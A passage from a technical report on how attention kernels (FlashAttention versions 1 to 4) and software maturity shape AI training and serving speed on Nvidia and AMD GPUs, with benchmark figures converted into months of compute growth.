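| Correction to earlier results | none | 2³⁻⁵ = 0.25 |
| New exponentials | 0.25 and 1 | 1 and 0.125 |
| Running total | 1.25 | 0.25 × 1.25 + 1.125 = 1.4375 |
| Running output | 0.25 × 10 + 1 × 20 = 22.5 | 0.25 × 22.5 + 1 × 30 + 0.125 × 40 = 40.625 |

The result is 40.625 / 1.4375, or 28.26. The ordinary method gives the four scores weights of 2, 8, 32 and 4, which total 46, and the weighted sum of the values is 1,300. Dividing 1,300 by 46 also gives 28.26, but the ordinary method requires all four scores at once.

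For a softmax on its own, the running version only cuts memory accesses from four per number to three. It saves far more inside attention, where the scores can stay on the chip. The method was published four years before a kernel made full use of it.

### Recomputing instead of storing

Training also needs the weights $P$ again in the backward pass, so standard code stores them. FlashAttention stores only the output and each row's maximum and total, then recalculates $P$ tile by tile in fast memory, which accounts for its extra arithmetic. This saves time as well as memory, although recomputation is usually slower, because the chip can recalculate the weights faster than it can fetch them. Attention's memory use now grows in proportion to $N$ instead of $N^2$, and in the tests it fell by a factor of 10 to 20.

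How much FlashAttention sped up a whole training run depended on what it was compared with. GPT-2 small took 2.7 days to train with FlashAttention, 4.7 days with Megatron-LM (Nvidia's training library), and 9.5 days with the popular Hugging Face version. These gains equal about four and nine months of compute growth. The gain was much smaller for BERT-large, an older language model, on texts of 512 tokens. Training took 17.4 minutes with FlashAttention and 20.0 minutes with the code that had set Nvidia's speed record, a gain equal to one month of compute growth.

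Dao and colleagues also proved that no exact attention method can reduce memory traffic below FlashAttention's by more than a constant factor across all sizes of fast memory. Most later gains therefore came from keeping the arithmetic units busier. Dao's team also warned that a kernel might not transfer from one GPU generation to the next.

### Version 2 and the A100

The first FlashAttention reached 25–40% of the A100's peak arithmetic rate, while a well-tuned matrix multiplication reaches 80–90%. *FlashAttention-2* (Dao, 2023) raised FlashAttention's rate to 50–73% of the peak.

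Part of the gain came from doing less work outside the tensor cores. An A100 performs 312 trillion operations a second in matrix multiplications but 19.5 trillion in other work, so an operation there takes 16 times as long. Version 1 divided the output by the running total after every block, but version 2 divides once at the end, as in the formulas above.

Dao also spread the work more evenly. The first version assigned each attention head (one of several attention calculations that run side by side) of each training text to one of the chip's 108 processors. Only a few long texts fit in a batch, so some processors were idle. Version 2 also divides each text, an idea Dao credits to Philippe Tillet's version in Triton. Within a processor, groups of threads used to split the keys and values among themselves, and then had to combine partial results through shared memory. In version 2 they split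 the queries instead, so each group can finish its own rows of the output without that step.

The new kernel was about twice as fast as the old one. Dao's training tests show how much of that survived in a whole run, in trillions of operations a second on each A100:

| Model and text length | Standard attention | FlashAttention | FlashAttention-2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.3 billion parameters, 2,000 tokens | 142 | 189 | 196 |
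| 1.3 billion parameters, 8,000 tokens | 72 | 170 | 220 |
| 2.7 billion parameters, 2,000 tokens | 149 | 189 | 205 |
| 2.7 billion parameters, 8,000 tokens | 80 | 175 | 225 |

For the smaller model, doubling the kernel's speed made training 4% faster with a context of 2,000 tokens and 29% faster with 8,000. Those gains were equivalent to eight days and nearly two months of compute growth, respectively.

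Dao calculates a utilisation of 72% for the fastest run, which is somewhat too high because the formula Dao follows counts every attention score. The kernel skips nearly half of them, since a language model can't use later tokens to predict earlier ones. This doesn't affect the comparisons within each row.

### Version 3 and the H100

When Dao ran version 2 on an H100, it reached 335 trillion operations a second, which was faster than on the A100 but only about 35% of the new chip's peak. Dao expected that using the H100's new instructions would speed it up by another factor of 1.5 to 2, but left that work for later.

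A year later, Shah, Bikshandi and colleagues (2024) achieved almost exactly that in *FlashAttention-3*. Their kernel was 1.5 to 2 times as fast as version 2 in the forward pass and 1.5 to 1.75 times in the backward pass. At best it reached 740 trillion operations a second, or 75% of the chip's peak.

The H100 also lets the tensor cores multiply while other units copy data or compute exponentials, but version 2 mostly did these things in turn. The exponentials had become slow relative to the multiplications. With vectors of 128 numbers, attention does 512 matrix operations for every exponential, and the H100 can do about 256 times as many matrix operations as exponentials a second. The exponentials therefore take about half as long as the multiplications, and if the two alternate, the tensor cores are idle for about a third of the time.

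In version 3, two groups of threads alternate, with one using the tensor cores while the other computes its softmax. In one test this raised the speed from 570 to 620–640 trillion operations a second, and starting the next multiplication before the current softmax had finished raised it further. Shah and colleagues then had to inspect the machine code, because Nvidia's compiler often reorders instructions and could have undone the overlap.

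### Version 4 and the B200

Version 3 does not run on Nvidia's Blackwell-generation B200, because that chip lacks the H100's matrix instructions. Version 2 still runs, but slowly. Nvidia found that at 32,768 tokens, version 4 was 3.6 times as fast as version 2 in the forward pass and 3.15 times as fast in the backward pass. If version 4 was near its best speed at that length, version 2 used about a fifth of the B200's peak. Version 2 had reached 73% of peak on the A100 and 35% on the H100.

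The reason is that the parts of the chip grew unevenly. Peak 16-bit matrix arithmetic rose from about 1 quadrillion operations a second on the H100 to 2.25 quadrillion on the B200. Zadouri, Hoehnerbach and colleagues (2026), in *FlashAttention-4*, compare what each of the chip's processors can do in one clock cycle:

| Unit | H100 | B200 |
|---|---|---|
| Tensor cores (16-bit operations) | 4,096 | 8,192 |
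| Exponential unit (exponentials) | 16 | 16 |
| Shared memory (bytes read) | 128 | 128 |

For a tile of 128 queries and 128 keys, each a vector of 128 numbers, the H100 takes 2,048 cycles to do the two matrix multiplications and 1,024 to do the exponentials. The B200 does the multiplications in 1,024 cycles but still takes 1,024 for the exponentials. A kernel that ran the two in turn would therefore need 2,048 cycles instead of 3,072, so doubling the speed of the tensor cores would make it only 1.5 times as fast per cycle.

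FlashAttention-4 computes some of the exponentials on the chip's general arithmetic units, which would otherwise have little to do. It splits the exponent into a whole number $n$ and a fraction $f$ between 0 and 1:

$$2^{n+f} = 2^n \cdot 2^f \qquad\qquad 2^f \approx 1 + 0.6951f + 0.2276f^2 + 0.0771f^3$$

Multiplying by $2^n$ takes little computation because computers store a number's power of two separately. For $2^{2.5}$, the polynomial approximates $2^{0.5}$ as 1.4141, and multiplying by 4 gives 5.6564, compared with the true value of 5.6569. The largest error is about 0.009%, while rounding to the 16-bit format used in the next step introduces errors of up to 0.39%, so the approximation makes almost no difference. The kernel handles only 10–25% of the exponentials this way because the calculation needs registers, which are already scarce.

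Version 4 also corrects earlier results less often. It updates the running maximum only when a new score is high enough that the correction factor would exceed 256. In the example with four scores, the maximum rose from 3 to 5, which required a correction factor of only 4, so version 4 would have kept the 3. The second block's exponentials would then be 4 and 0.5, the total 5.75 and the output 162.5. Dividing the output by the total gives 28.26, as before.

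As in version 3, two tiles take turns on the tensor cores. A separate group of threads now makes the corrections, so the softmax does not have to wait for them. The main limit in the backward pass is shared memory: accessing it takes 3,328 cycles per tile, while the multiplications take 2,560. Zadouri and colleagues keep more of the intermediate results in a new memory next to the tensor cores. They also use a B200 feature that lets two blocks of threads each load half of a matrix they both need, which cuts the shared-memory time to 2,688 cycles.

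The finished kernel reaches up to 1,613 trillion operations a second, or 71% of the peak. It was up to 1.3 times as fast as the attention kernel in version 9.13 of Nvidia's cuDNN library and up to 2.7 times as fast as one written in Triton. The lead over cuDNN did not last, because the team shared its methods with Nvidia. According to Nvidia's *Release Notes*, cuDNN 9.13.1 gained 5–10% on several kinds of attention, partly from optimisations "inspired by" FlashAttention-4. The latest cuDNN is about as fast as the team's kernel, according to the team's blog post, *FlashAttention-4*.

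This is co-design mainly from the software side, because the team changed the algorithm to suit a finished chip. The B300 has since doubled the B200's speed at computing exponentials, which makes the polynomial less useful and changes the best balance again. People are still finding improvements for Blackwell. *Efficient FlashAttention on Blackwell via Fixed-Shift Softmax and Persistent Scheduling* (2026) uses the first block of each row to set the value that softmax subtracts, keeps that value fixed, and recomputes any tile that fails a numerical check. Google's AlphaEvolve, an AI system that searches for better programs, has also sped up an attention kernel.

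### How long the chips went without a matching kernel

Smith's *NVIDIA: H100 Hopper Accelerator Now in Full Production* (2022) reported in September 2022 that the first H100 systems would ship in October. Volume shipments of Blackwell chips began around the end of 2024. According to the blog post on FlashAttention-4, its code was first released eight months before the post, or about July 2025. NVIDIA introduced native attention for Blackwell in cuDNN 9.7.0, which came out in early 2025, though the release notes are undated.

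| Chip | First shipments | Kernel | Release | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 2020 | FlashAttention | May 2022 | about 2 years |
| A100 | 2020 | FlashAttention-2 | July 2023 | about 3 years |
| H100 | October 2022 | FlashAttention-3 | July 2024 | 21 months |
| B200 | around the end of 2024 | cuDNN 9.7.0 | early 2025 | a few months at most |
| B200 | around the end of 2024 | FlashAttention-4, first code | about July 2025 | about 7 months |
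| B200 | around the end of 2024 | FlashAttention-4, paper | March 2026 | about 15 months |

The A100 delays were different because nobody had yet invented the kernel. Most of that time went into finding a better way to compute attention, which would also have helped on older chips.

The H100 is the clearest case of a delay in adapting a known method to a new chip, but 21 months is an upper limit on that delay. Shah and colleagues mention that cuDNN 9 and Hazy Research's kernels already used the H100's new instructions. In their tests, FlashAttention-3 beat cuDNN only on texts of about 1,000 tokens or more. Companies using cuDNN, Nvidia's library, therefore had a reasonably fast kernel before July 2024. Researchers who wanted to change the attention formula had fewer options because cuDNN's code is closed.

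Nvidia had a native attention kernel for the B200 almost immediately, but it was not yet very good. The company reported significant speedups for attention in cuDNN 9.8.0, and further gains followed up to version 9.13.1. The first FlashAttention-4 code may also have lacked some of what the paper describes.

These delays are long compared with the time a chip is the newest. In *Programming Techniques for Optimizing ML on GPUs*, Jia (2025) says hardware generations are two to three years apart and argues that good systems and compilers take much longer to build. FlashAttention-3 came out only about five months before Blackwell chips began shipping in volume. The wait for openly available code was shorter for the B200 than for the H100, perhaps because Nvidia engineers co-wrote both later versions, but two chips are too few to establish a trend.

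Kernels compiled with Triton were still slower than those rewritten for each chip. A Triton version of FlashAttention-2 that used the H100's instructions was up to 1.5 times slower than FlashAttention-3. On the B200, the Triton kernel was 2.1 to 2.7 times slower than FlashAttention-4 in the forward pass.

### What the delay cost in training time

Attention is only part of a training run, and its share depends on the length of the texts and the size of the model. By the formula that Dao uses, processing one text takes

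$$6 \times N \times \text{parameters} + 12 \times \text{layers} \times \text{width} \times N^2$$

operations, where the width is the number of values that represent each token and the second term is attention. A conventional transformer has about $12 \times \text{layers} \times \text{width}^2$ parameters. If the kernel skips half of the scores, the ratio of attention to everything else comes to $N / (12 \times \text{width})$. A model with a width of 8,192, which is typical at around 70 billion parameters, then does one-twelfth as much arithmetic in attention as elsewhere on texts of 8,192 tokens, and one-third as much on texts of 32,768.

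The time estimates are based on the other arithmetic running at 80% of the chip's peak. Version 2 runs at 35% of peak on the H100 and about 20% on the B200, where cuDNN 9.13 runs at about 60%. The resulting speedups are 1.7 times for version 3 over version 2, and 3.3 times for version 4 over version 2 and 1.2 times over cuDNN.

| Change of kernel | Text length | Attention's share of the time | Time saved | Compute growth |
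|---|---|---|---|---|
| H100, version 2 to version 3 | 8,192 | 16% | 7% | 15 days |
| H100, version 2 to version 3 | 32,768 | 43% | 18% | 1.5 months |
| B200, version 2 to version 4 | 8,192 | 25% | 17% | 1.4 months |
| B200, version 2 to version 4 | 32,768 | 57% | 40% | 3.8 months |
| B200, cuDNN 9.13 to version 4 | 8,192 | 10% | 2% | 4 days |
| B200, cuDNN 9.13 to version 4 | 32,768 | 31% | 5% | 12 days |

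These are rough estimates. Dao's tests of the model with 1.3 billion parameters, which has a width of 2,048, provide a check on the method. For the step from version 1 to version 2, the method predicts a speedup of 1.29 times at 8,000 tokens, which matches Dao's measurement, and 1.09 times at 2,000 tokens, where Dao measured 1.04. Attention's share would be smaller than in the table for large runs on thousands of GPUs, because they also spend time on the network and on other memory-bound work.

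An H100 that trained continuously on 8,192-token texts from October 2022 to July 2024, using FlashAttention-2 throughout, would have wasted about six weeks of those 21 months. That would have been expensive for anyone paying for thousands of GPUs, but it would hardly have changed what a laboratory could train.

The kernels people used while waiting for the best one mattered more than its release date. A B200 owner who stayed with FlashAttention-2 lost about a sixth of the training time at 8,192 tokens, while one who used cuDNN 9.13 lost about a sixtieth. An adequate kernel therefore eliminated most of the loss well before an excellent one was available.

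### What longer context windows owe to the kernel

A model's context window is the amount of text it can take in at once. In July 2023 Dao described 2,000 tokens as the standard limit and listed newer models with longer windows: GPT-4 (32,000), MosaicML's MPT (65,000) and Anthropic's Claude (100,000).

FlashAttention removed an obstacle to handling long inputs by never storing the full grid of attention scores. At 131,072 tokens, the scores for one attention head in one layer fill 34 GB in 16-bit numbers, and a large model has dozens of heads in each layer. In the 2022 tests, GPT-2 small with FlashAttention trained on texts of 4,000 tokens in 3.6 days, less time than Megatron-LM needed for texts of 1,000 tokens, and it predicted text slightly better. FlashAttention also made possible the first transformer to beat chance on Path-X, a test that requires following a line through an image fed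 in as 16,000 pixels. The model got 61.4% right, compared with 50% for guessing.

Markus Rabe and Charles Staats had already shown in 2021 that attention does not need memory proportional to $N^2$. FlashAttention's contribution was to run faster as well as save memory, so developers had no reason to avoid it. *Not All Attention Is Equal* (2026), a survey of attention methods, credits this family of kernels with making exact attention about as fast as approximate attention, though with modest gains on older chips.

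The amount of arithmetic still grows with the square of the length of the text. Version 2 was twice as fast as version 1, so developers could train on texts of 16,000 tokens for the same price as 8,000 before. That doubling alone cannot explain a move from 2,000 tokens to 100,000. Developers also had much more computing power each year, and they could save money by training mostly on shorter texts and switching to longer ones near the end.

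Long contexts create another memory problem, which FlashAttention does not solve. As a model generates text, it keeps the keys and values of all earlier tokens in a cache. For a model with 80 layers and 64 heads of 128 numbers each, the cache for 131,072 tokens takes 344 GB, more than four H100s can hold. Grouped-query attention shrinks the cache by having several query heads share one set of keys and values. With eight query heads per set, the cache takes 43 GB. This is a change to the model itself, and FlashAttention only has to support it.

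So the kernel was probably necessary but not sufficient for training on long texts at a reasonable price. The months of compute growth in the tables above understate its value here, because they were calculated as if people would have run the same training without it. With standard attention, many of the long-context runs would not have fitted into memory.

### Faster compilation for kernel developers

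The authors wrote the first three versions in C++, using templates that the compiler expands into a separate program for each combination of settings. FlashAttention-4 uses CuTe-DSL, Nvidia's language for writing kernels in Python. It offers the same low-level control over the chip but compiles much faster. Zadouri and colleagues timed the compilation of a single kernel:

| | Version 3 (C++) | Version 4 (CuTe-DSL) | Ratio |
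|---|---|---|---|
| Forward pass | 55 seconds | 2.5 seconds | 22× |
| Backward pass | 45 seconds | 1.4 seconds | 32× |

Faster compilation saves engineers' time but doesn't make a model train faster, so the saving can't be converted into an equivalent amount of compute growth. A developer who changes and recompiles the forward kernel 50 times a day would wait 46 minutes with the old tool and 2 minutes with the new one. Versions 2 and 3 also usually needed hundreds of kernels compiled in advance to cover the different forms of attention. At 50 seconds each, 300 kernels would take over four hours on a single processor core.

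Zadouri and colleagues say that people with only a few months of GPU programming experience can now make useful additions, and that developers have already built FlexAttention on top of version 4 without changing its core. If they are right, this would help with the problem FlexAttention first addressed, that changing the attention formula meant losing the fast kernel. But they measured compile times, not how long kernels take to develop. Much of the work on version 4 was finding which unit of the B200 slowed the others and redesigning the algorithm around it, and a faster compiler shortens only some of that work. CuTe-DSL also produces code only for Nvidia's GPUs, so a team moving to another company's chip cannot reuse these kernels.

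## AMD accelerators: comparable chips with less mature software

AMD's GPUs match or exceed Nvidia's in advertised arithmetic speed and memory, but they cannot run CUDA code, and AMD's own platform, ROCm, is younger and has far fewer users. Comparing the two companies' chips therefore comes close to isolating the effect of software, although networking and rack design also differ. AMD has also greatly improved its software for chips it had already sold, and comparing those chips' performance before and after the updates holds the hardware fixed.

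### The MI300X in 2024

AMD launched the MI300X in late 2023 as a rival to the H100. *MI300X vs H100 vs H200 Benchmark Part 1* (Patel, Nishball and Knuhtsen, 2024) describes five months of tests by SemiAnalysis, a chip-industry research firm. The simplest test multiplied large 16-bit matrices, mostly in sizes that Meta had used to train a Llama language model.

| | MI300X | H100 |
|---|---|---|
| Memory | 192 GB | 80 GB |
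| Memory speed | 5.3 TB/s | 3.35 TB/s |
| Peak speed (trillion operations a second) | 1,307 | 989 |
| Measured speed | about 620 | about 720 |
| Share of peak | 47% | 73% |

If the MI300X had reached the same share of its peak as the H100, it would have run 1.53 times as fast as it did, a difference equal to 3.2 months of compute growth. Software probably doesn't explain all of the difference, because a chip's power limit can also keep it below its peak.

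The measured speed came from a special build prepared by one of AMD's principal engineers, and AMD's public software was slower still. The H100 trained all four test models faster than AMD's chips did with that build or any public one. AMD then supplied an unfinished development build dated 21 December. With it, the same chips were faster than the H100 on two Llama models but still slower on a small GPT model and on Mistral 7B. The Llama result is stronger evidence than the matrix test that software was limiting the chips, because it covers the whole training step and AMD had changed only the software. Patel and colleagues expected these improvements to reach the public version one or two quarters later.

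Mistral 7B was difficult because each token attends only to a window of recent tokens. FlexAttention could generate a fast kernel for this on Nvidia's chips from August 2024, but it took about six months longer to work properly on AMD's. Without FlexAttention on AMD's chip, the H100 was more than 2.5 times as fast, a gap equal to at least 6.8 months of compute growth.

Several of the other faults came from software running the wrong kernel. AMD has two matrix libraries, and the newer one is better tuned for the MI300X. PyTorch has two common ways to request a matrix multiplication. For a couple of months in 2024, the one most models rely on still used the older library, while the other used the newer library. Even the newer library usually picked a poor kernel for a given matrix size. Users could correct this with a tuning tool, but it took one to two hours and had to be rerun after even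 small code changes.

For part of that summer, PyTorch's built-in attention ran at less than 20 trillion operations a second on the MI300X, under 2% of the chip's peak. Another bug crashed attention when a user turned on torch.compile. AMD had fixed that bug internally by 30 May, but no public version of PyTorch included the fix until October.

Some of the gap remained after these fixes. *AI Application Benchmarking* (2026) still found the MI300X generally slower than the H100 and H200 in training, and runs sometimes took 15 minutes to start. However, the test did not isolate the effect of number formats, and PyTorch Lightning, a popular training tool, often defaults to slower, more precise arithmetic on AMD's chips.

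### Why new kernels appear on Nvidia first

*AMD 2.0* (Patel, Chen and Nishball, 2025) attributes CUDA's advantage mainly to the four million developers outside Nvidia who use it. When researchers invent an operation, they usually write its first kernel in CUDA. FlashAttention came with CUDA code, and AMD took several quarters to produce its own optimised attention. Mamba's inventors released only a CUDA version, which AMD's engineers later ported. CUDA's larger user base also finds and reports bugs sooner.

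PyTorch's developers run automatic tests whenever they change the code. Until December 2024, none of those tests ran on AMD's MI300X, so a change could break PyTorch on that chip without anyone noticing. AMD then supplied chips for testing. By April 2025, its GPUs passed 77% of the tests of torch.compile with varying input sizes, compared with more than 90% for Nvidia's.

AMD also paid its engineers less than Nvidia did and gave them less than a twentieth as many GPUs, according to Patel and colleagues. In 2024, the team responsible for RCCL, AMD's library for exchanging data between GPUs, had steady access to fewer than 32 MI300Xs, while the team behind Nvidia's equivalent, NCCL, could use a cluster of 11,000 H100s. The difference matters because some communication problems appear only when many GPUs work together.

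### Faster serving on unchanged chips

SemiAnalysis runs a benchmark called InferenceX, which repeatedly measures how fast different chips serve language models. A server can produce more tokens by handling many users at once, but each user then waits longer. The benchmark therefore compares the chips' total output at the same response speed.

In *InferenceX v2*, Patel, Quilici and Shan (2026) tracked the performance of the MI355X, AMD's competitor to the B200, when serving DeepSeek R1, a large Chinese language model, in 4-bit numbers. The chip's output rose by up to a factor of two between December 2025 and January 2026. In under two months, AMD achieved a gain equal to 5.2 months of compute growth. The exact factor is uncertain because AMD often used private software builds before January, so earlier runs are hard to compare with later ones.

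The performance of the H200, an H100 with more and faster memory, did not improve in the four months from October. It was running Nvidia's own serving program, TensorRT-LLM, and was already close to its theoretical limit. Over the same period, the newer B200's output with the open-source program SGLang doubled at some response speeds. So only part of AMD's rapid progress was specific to AMD, since new chips typically improve quickly.

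An even larger gain followed on Qwen3.5, another Chinese model. According to SemiAnalysis' *InferenceX Research*, the MI355X's peak output rose from 1,300 to 6,400 tokens a second per GPU between February and May 2026. Three of the changes were new kernels, but AMD also began splitting the model over two or four GPUs instead of eight, so the kernels account for only part of the 4.9-fold gain.

### Three optimisations that did not combine

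Large AI companies combine several methods to serve models cheaply. They read prompts on one group of GPUs and generate replies on another, because arithmetic speed limits reading, while memory speed limits generation. Some models contain many small networks called "experts", and each token uses only a few of them. Companies spread these experts over many GPUs, a method called wide expert parallelism. They also store numbers in 4 bits, which saves memory and speeds up arithmetic.

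AMD had working versions of these methods, but they were much less effective together. With 8-bit numbers and separate GPUs for reading prompts and generating output, the MI355X roughly matched the B200 when both used SGLang. With 4-bit numbers, it fell well behind. In one test, the MI355X drafted several tokens at a time to speed up generation and the B200 did not, but the MI355X was barely faster. None of AMD's best configurations spread experts over more than eight GPUs.

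According to Patel and colleagues' model of the hardware, separating the two stages should have made the MI355X much faster than a single server. Instead it made the chip slower at high response speeds, which they attribute to kernels and communication that had not been optimised for using the methods together. Each method affects how the others run. Spreading the experts gives each GPU different matrix sizes and requires a data exchange at every expert layer, while 4-bit numbers change how the data is packed. A kernel tuned for one of these changes may not suit the arrays produced by both.

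### What long agent sessions revealed

In August 2026, SemiAnalysis added a test called AgentX, which replays the traffic of real coding sessions with AI agents. *AgentX* (Quilici, Shan and Ibarra, 2026) reports a median input of 142,000 tokens, compared with 8,000 or fewer in earlier InferenceX tests. An agent sends its whole history again at every step, so a server saves a lot of work by reusing its cache of keys and values.

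When GPU memory fills up, the server can move part of this cache to its ordinary memory and copy it back later. In a test of ATOM, AMD's own serving program, copying back the cache for 32,000 tokens took 0.32 seconds, while recomputing it took about 2.5 seconds. But vLLM, a widely used open-source program, could not use this method efficiently on AMD's chips. The cache consists of many separate blocks, and until version 7.14, ROCm lacked `hipMemcpyBatchAsync`, which copies many blocks in one request, so vLLM had to copy them one after another, with overhead for each copy.

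On the MiniMax M3 model, all of Nvidia's best configurations for more than 20 simultaneous sessions moved part of the cache to ordinary memory, and none of AMD's did. SemiAnalysis' *MiniMax M3 on AgentX* points out that a test with fixed-length prompts would never have used the function missing from AMD's configurations.

ATOM had its own problems because AMD had designed it for single questions and answers. DeepSeek V4, a successor to R1, includes layers that attend only to a window of recent tokens. To resume a session, the server needs both the long cache and the window at the point where the session stopped. ATOM often kept the cache but discarded the window, so it had to recompute more than nine-tenths of the matches it found. Keeping selected windows raised the share of input it could reuse from 5.6% to 96.45%. In another case, a fixed setting divided the attention work for a single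 user into only 16 pieces, which left 240 of the chip's 256 processors idle.

Before 21 August, the MI355X with SGLang matched the B200 with vLLM on performance per dollar when serving DeepSeek V4 Pro, judged by the total time to answer a request. The B200 then moved ahead because Nvidia and Inferact, a company that develops vLLM, made vLLM faster. SemiAnalysis' *DeepSeek V4 Pro on AgentX* notes that the B200 with SGLang had been ahead all along, so AMD had only matched the slower of two options for Nvidia's chip.

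Even a small fix can change such results. SGLang could compile a new kernel for almost every request, because each request had a different length. Its developers made the length an ordinary input, so one compiled kernel could handle every length. With 384 simultaneous sessions, this raised output by 27%, equivalent to 1.8 months of compute growth.

The results also depend on the test. Signal65's *AMD Instinct MI355X vs NVIDIA HGX B200* (2026) put the AMD chip 30% ahead on one model, 27% ahead on another and 14% behind on a third. Its tests in July did not replay AgentX's sessions. On those sessions, Quilici and colleagues found Nvidia more than 20 times better on Qwen3.5 at one response speed, despite AMD's gains on that model in the spring. They attribute AMD's poor results on MiniMax M3, especially with long inputs, to managers who encouraged engineers to tune only for short, single-question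 sessions.

### Nvidia chips without the right kernels

Poor software support can also slow Nvidia's chips. Kimi K3, a Chinese model with 2.8 trillion parameters, does not fit on a server with eight B200s, so its layers must be divided between servers. Until shortly before the August tests, vLLM could not combine this division of layers with drafting several tokens at once, so the MI355X was much faster than the B200. In the first week after the model's release, AMD's chip was itself unusable with vLLM for long sessions.

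A chip can have mature software for one model and poor software for another. Nvidia's Hopper generation (including the H100 and H200) ran Kimi K3 badly. It needed custom kernels for splitting the model's work across 32 GPUs, and nobody had written them. SemiAnalysis' *Kimi K3 on AgentX* describes this as a bigger obstacle than the hardware. That may be right, but Hopper chips also have less memory than newer ones, and nobody can measure how much of the problem is software until the kernels exist. The same chips had served DeepSeek R1 well for a long time because engineers had kept improving its kernels.

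### What Meta changed to train on AMD

*Architecting for Hardware Diversity* (Zhang, Rahman and colleagues, 2026) describes how Meta and AMD prepared the MI350X, a lower-power version of the MI355X, to train the models that recommend posts and advertisements. The MI350X has almost the same peak speed as the B200 (2,300 trillion operations a second against 2,250), the same memory speed and 1.6 times as much memory.

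A translation tool converts most CUDA code into code that AMD's chips can run, but the result is often slow because it still reflects the design of Nvidia's hardware. For example, RCCL, AMD's library for communication between GPUs, began as a copy of Nvidia's NCCL. One of its methods wrote data in units of 128 bytes, but AMD's cache works in units of 64, so every write was split in two. A new method with 64-byte packets made two common exchanges twice as fast. Together with other changes, it raised RCCL from half of NCCL's speed to within 10–15% of it.

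Shared counters also caused delays. The MI350X has eight compute dies, each with its own cache, and when thousands of threads add to the same counter, the dies must coordinate every update. Meta's engineers rewrote one kernel with this problem so that each block of 1,024 threads first adds up its own results and then updates the shared counter once. In a test where a tenth of the inputs triggered an update, the kernel's running time fell from 9.0 to 2.1 milliseconds.

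An attention kernel had a similar problem. Removing the shared updates cut its time from 32 to 14 milliseconds and made training the whole model 25% faster, a gain equal to 1.7 months of compute growth. By Amdahl's law, the kernel had taken about 36% of the running time before the change. AI agents helped with this and other parts of the port.

Meta and AMD also replaced the slow search for suitable matrix kernels with a program, Origami, that estimates each candidate's running time from the chip's cache sizes, memory speed and arithmetic rate. Origami selects a kernel in microseconds, and the kernels it selects run at 93% of the speed of those found by exhaustive search.

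For one model that ranks posts, all this work made training 1.5 times as fast as it was with the direct translation. Using the larger memory sped up training by a factor of 1.26, mainly through bigger batches and less recomputation, and better kernels contributed the remaining factor of about 1.19. The memory changes were equivalent to 1.7 months of compute growth, and the better kernels to 1.3 months.

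The MI350X trained ten models in commercial use at an average of 101% of the B200's speed, with results from 82% to 130%. Its matrix multiplications still took 1.3 to 1.7 times as long. Part of that gap is due to hardware. The MI350X has no circuits for TF32, a number format some of the models use, so it replaces each TF32 multiplication with three 16-bit ones. This explains most of the shortfall on the slowest model.

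The average somewhat overstates how well AMD compares, because Meta runs its B200s at 750 watts instead of the usual 1,000, while its MI350Xs run at 1,000. It also doesn't show that AMD had caught up on language models, which depend more heavily on large matrix multiplications. Meta has trained language models on more than 2,000 MI350Xs, but Zhang and colleagues leave the performance results for a later paper.

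The paper does not state how long the work took. AMD described the chip's architecture in June 2025 and the paper appeared in October 2026, so the work took at most about 16 months if it began with that announcement. The paper has 58 authors, which suggests a large effort, although they also worked on reliability, power and monitoring. Few other customers could assign so many people to one chip, but Meta and AMD have added their improvements to PyTorch, Triton and ROCm, where others can use them.

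### Compilers that produce wrong answers

Immature software can also make a model give worse answers, and this is not limited to AMD. In *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025), Anthropic traced some of its Claude models' poor replies from August and September 2025 to XLA, Google's compiler for TPUs. A language model generates text by choosing among the most probable next tokens. XLA had carried out some of the steps in 32-bit arithmetic and others in 16-bit, so the steps could identify different tokens as the most probable, and the top token was sometimes dropped. Anthropic added a workaround in December 2024 and removed it in August 2025, after rewriting the code to fix the mismatch. Removing it exposed a separate compiler bug in a fast, approximate method for finding the top tokens. The method sometimes returned completely wrong results, but only for certain batch sizes and model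 settings, and the fault could vanish when engineers turned on debugging tools. Anthropic switched to an exact method that was slightly slower. Speed benchmarks measure neither the weeks spent finding the bug nor the drop in answer quality in the meantime.

### Networking, racks and help from the manufacturers

Better software could not have closed all of the measured gap between AMD and Nvidia, because some of it comes from how their chips connect. An MI300X can send a combined 448 GB a second to the other seven GPUs in its server, but only 64 GB a second to any one of them. An H100 is connected through a switch and can send its full 450 GB a second to any other GPU in its server. When Patel and colleagues trained on two servers, the H100 was 10–25% faster. In a test with 32 GPUs, AMD's network took twice as long to combine results.

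Rack design distorts comparisons even more. Nvidia's GB200 NVL72 links 72 GPUs in one rack, while AMD's MI355X servers link eight. At one response speed, each GPU in the GB200 rack produced nearly three times as many tokens as a B200, although both use Blackwell chips. We would therefore learn little about software by comparing the MI355X with the GB200. The B200 is a fairer comparison because it also comes in servers of eight.

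The number of engineers is one of the reasons for the software gap, and it also affects how far the benchmark results apply to other users. Nvidia and AMD both supply InferenceX with hardware, and their engineers help tune the configurations and fix bugs. In 2024, several AMD teams helped SemiAnalysis get its tests working, while Nvidia assigned one engineer, who had little to do. The results therefore measure how the chips perform with the manufacturer's help. A customer without that help would probably get lower performance from either chip, with a greater loss on AMD's.

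### What the gap cost users and the field

A platform's software affects all of the running time, so even moderate faults can be expensive.

| Chip and task | Speedup that better software gave or could have given | Months of compute growth |
|---|---|---|
| MI300X, matrix multiplication, 2024 | up to 1.53× | up to 3.2 |
| MI300X, Mistral 7B, to match the H100, 2024 | over 2.5× | over 6.8 |
| MI355X, serving DeepSeek R1, December 2025 to January 2026 | up to 2× | up to 5.2 |
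| MI350X, one Meta model, kernels only, 2026 | 1.19× | 1.3 |

For common models, the gap set users back by roughly one to five months of compute growth, and for models with unusual attention, by more than half a year. These figures describe the gap at one moment. The MI300X's public software was due to catch up on standard Llama models about 15 to 18 months after the chip's launch, by which time Nvidia's Blackwell chips were already shipping. If the gap had stayed at its December 2024 size, a buyer who trained continuously from launch until the software caught up would have lost the equivalent of five or six months of work.

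The effect on the field was much smaller. During 2024, AMD raised its forecast for that year's data-centre GPU sales from $4 billion to $5 billion, while investors had expected $6–8 billion based on its supplies of memory and chip packaging. AMD had around 5% of the market. If it had sold $8 billion worth of chips, and every extra chip had added to the world's supply, total supply would have been about 3% larger, equal to roughly a week of compute growth. The true loss was probably smaller still, because most buyers who avoided AMD could buy Nvidia's chips instead.

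Customers also had reasons other than software to choose Nvidia's GPUs over AMD's. SemiAnalysis found that the MI325X, AMD's next chip, arrived so late that most customers chose Nvidia's B200 instead. Few cloud companies rented out AMD's GPUs, which kept short-term rental prices high. But software clearly mattered in 2024. Shan, Nishball and Xie (2026) recall in *Can AMD break the CUDA Moat?* that when SemiAnalysis published its first tests, it gave AMD no chance of closing the gap with Nvidia, but changed its mind about six months later as AMD improved.

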